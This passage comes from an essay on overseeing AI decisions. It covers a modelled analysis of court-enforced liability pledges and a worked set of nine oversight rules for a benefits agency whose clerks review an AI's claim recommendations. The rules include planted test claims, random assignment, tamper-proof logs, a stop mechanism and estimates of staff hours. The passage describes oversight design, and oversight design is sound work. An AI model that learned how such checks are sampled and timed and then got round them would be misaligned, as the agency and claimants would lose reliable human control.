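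Bauer's main result concerns that last condition. In the model, courts enforce more than plain compensation only if they recognise the upkeep of human skill as a legitimate interest, and they recognise it only if pledges already distinguish good firms from bad ones. Pledges can do that only if people expect courts to enforce them. This circular dependence has two stable outcomes, and for England, Bauer puts the dividing line between them at 1.77 times the loss. If people expect courts to enforce more than that, pledges become established. If they expect less, expectations fall until courts award only compensation and pledges no longer distinguish good firms from bad ones. If insurers stopped covering AI liability for long enough, the market could move to this second outcome and stay there even after insurers returned.

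A computer has checked the core of the proof, but not the assumptions about courts and markets. Bauer calibrated the numbers rather than estimating them from data. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. The paper discloses that Bauer's compliance firm and sales of Bauer's practitioner book on the subject could gain if companies took up the idea.

Another weakness of the pledge is that it pays the customer, which for benefits software is the agency, not the claimant whose benefit the agency wrongly refused. A firm with a very reliable AI might also be able to afford the pledge even if its overseers were useless. Planted test cases measure the overseers directly and don't depend on how judges treat penalty clauses. A pledge could still be a useful addition, because a firm with money at stake has less reason to make its own tests easy.

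### A set of rules for a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system that recommends whether to grant or refuse 10,000 claims a month. Twelve clerks check the recommendations and have about ten minutes for each. They override 5 percent, or 500, of which 300 turn a refusal into an award and 200 turn an award into a refusal. The agency could adopt these rules:

1. Before launch, the clerks work through several hundred old claims with known answers, some with wrong recommendations. The agency publishes how many errors they caught and how many they added, and goes ahead only after the elected body that supervises it approves.
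2. Software assigns claims to clerks at random, and clerks can override only the claims they receive. They must hand back any claim from someone they know. The right lapses after six months unless a manager renews it.
3. One clerk can turn a refusal into an award, up to a set amount, because a delay could cost the claimant their home. Larger awards need a second clerk. So does every override that takes an award away, and the second clerk decides without seeing the first one's view.
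4. Clerks name a checkable fact for each override and for a random 5 percent of approvals.
5. The log records what the clerk saw, which version of the system produced it, and what the clerk changed. An audit office outside the clerks' chain of command keeps a copy for three years, and neither clerks nor managers can edit it.
6. Auditors read a tenth of the overrides and 1 percent of the approvals each month. They look more closely at clerks with unusual rates, but nobody's pay or promotion depends on the rate.
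7. Each clerk receives ten planted claims a month. In half of them the recommendation is wrong, and in the rest it is correct but looks strange.
8. Any clerk can stop the recommendations for one type of claim. Existing payments continue, and staff decide new claims by hand. Any two of three duty managers can restart the system, and the clerk who stopped it cannot block them. The agency rehearses this twice a year and times it.
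9. The agency doesn't punish honest mistakes. It tells a clerk the same day if an override looks improper, and it disciplines people who falsify reasons or favour friends. Managers who want clerks to treat a group of claims differently must say so in writing, and the instruction goes into the log.

Random assignment costs the agency almost nothing, and it leaves a clerk who wants to help a cousin with only a one-in-twelve chance of receiving the claim. The planted claims would give the agency 720 wrong recommendations a year, enough to estimate the share of them that the office catches to within about 4 percentage points. For a single clerk the margin would be about 13 points, so the agency should use the results to judge the system of oversight and be slow to use them against individuals.

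These rules take a moderate amount of staff time to run. If a second opinion takes ten minutes, a written reason two and an audit fifteen, then each month second opinions on the 200 withdrawn awards take about 33 hours, written reasons 33, audits 36 and planted claims 20. The total is about 122 hours, slightly less than one more full-time clerk would work, excluding second opinions on large awards, the drills and the test before launch. An agency that can't spare the hours should probably cut the written reasons for routine overrides first, because their benefit is the least certain, and keep the planted claims, because without them it would not know whether its clerks catch anything.
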